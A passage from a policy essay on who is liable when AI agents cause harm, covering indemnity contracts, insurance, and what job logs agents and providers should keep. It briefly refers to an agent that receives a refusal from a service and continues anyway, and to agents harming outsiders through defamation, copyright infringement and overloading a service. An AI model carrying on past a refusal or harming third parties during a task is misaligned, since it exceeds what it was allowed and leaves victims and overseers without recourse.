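Legislators also need to decide who counts as the developer when an agent provider builds on another company's model. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential liability gaps remain, especially for model developers.

### How contracts move the loss

Companies are already dividing responsibility by contract, without waiting for these bills. Since 2023, several large AI companies have promised to cover business customers' losses from copyright claims over AI output. These promises, called indemnities, commonly exclude customers who switched off safety filters, altered the output, knew it was likely to infringe, or had no right to use the material they put in.

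The last exclusion could easily matter in the restaurant example. If the freelancer wins $10,000 from the agent provider, the provider may ask the generator's operator to cover it. The operator can answer that the claim arose from the article, which the provider's agent supplied. The provider may then ask the user to pay, because providers' terms often require users to cover such claims. If that requirement is enforceable, a user paying $20 a month could owe the whole $10,000.

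Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to protect themselves further by making human oversight a condition of their contracts. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers can ask users to approve an agent's actions afterwards, which makes a harmful result look like the user's decision.

These contracts don't bind outsiders. The freelancer and the restaurant's owner never agreed to a liability cap, so they can claim their full loss from anyone who is liable under copyright or defamation law. But it is hard for them to find such a person, prove the case and collect the money. A researcher whose database query failed because agents had overloaded the service has no obvious claim.

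A liable user may also have no money. Yao accepts that dividing fault doesn't help a victim then and suggests compulsory insurance or no-fault funds. Insurers have begun selling policies for AI liability, and Yao proposes lower premiums for agents with good safeguards. Voluntary insurance is less likely to help the victims of people like MJ Rathbun's operator, who ran free software anonymously.

### What the records have to show

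None of these rules works well if nobody can reconstruct the job. For the restaurant post, a useful log would contain:

- the user's exact words, and the settings and permissions in force
- each service the agent contacted, whose account or key it used, and any refusal it received
- the prompt it sent to the generator, and the text and picture that came back
- what the user saw before publication, and whether they approved it
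- the versions of the model and the agent software, and the number of paid requests

Each service's records also need an identifier that links them to the same job. A signed request can identify the agent provider, but the provider has to keep a private record of which user was behind it. Otherwise, the blog host can trace the post only to the provider. If a second agent did part of the work, its operator must keep matching records too.

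Mukherjee and Chang object that logs record an AI system's inputs and outputs, not how it arrived at its output. But a court often needs to know only that the agent received a refusal and continued.

A harder problem is that the company with the most to lose usually holds the log. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers facing liability may discard their records. Yao would let courts presume against a company that controlled the logging but can't produce a proper log. Similarly, the EU's revised directive lets a court presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it was ordered to produce. If the agent runs on the user's own machine, the user may be the one with a reason to delete the log.

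Two bills in the US House would address parts of this problem. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, under which a federal standards agency would write standards, voluntary for most organisations, to help companies identify agents on their networks and know who is behind them. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes another that would require companies to preserve forensic records after certain incidents. That bill targets dangerous AI systems, so it probably wouldn't help a restaurant trace a false blog post.

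Keeping every log forever would be risky, since an agent's records can include private emails and paid articles. A provider could keep full records for, say, a year, and longer if someone complains. That would give the restaurant's owner time to act without giving every website a file on the people who send agents to it.
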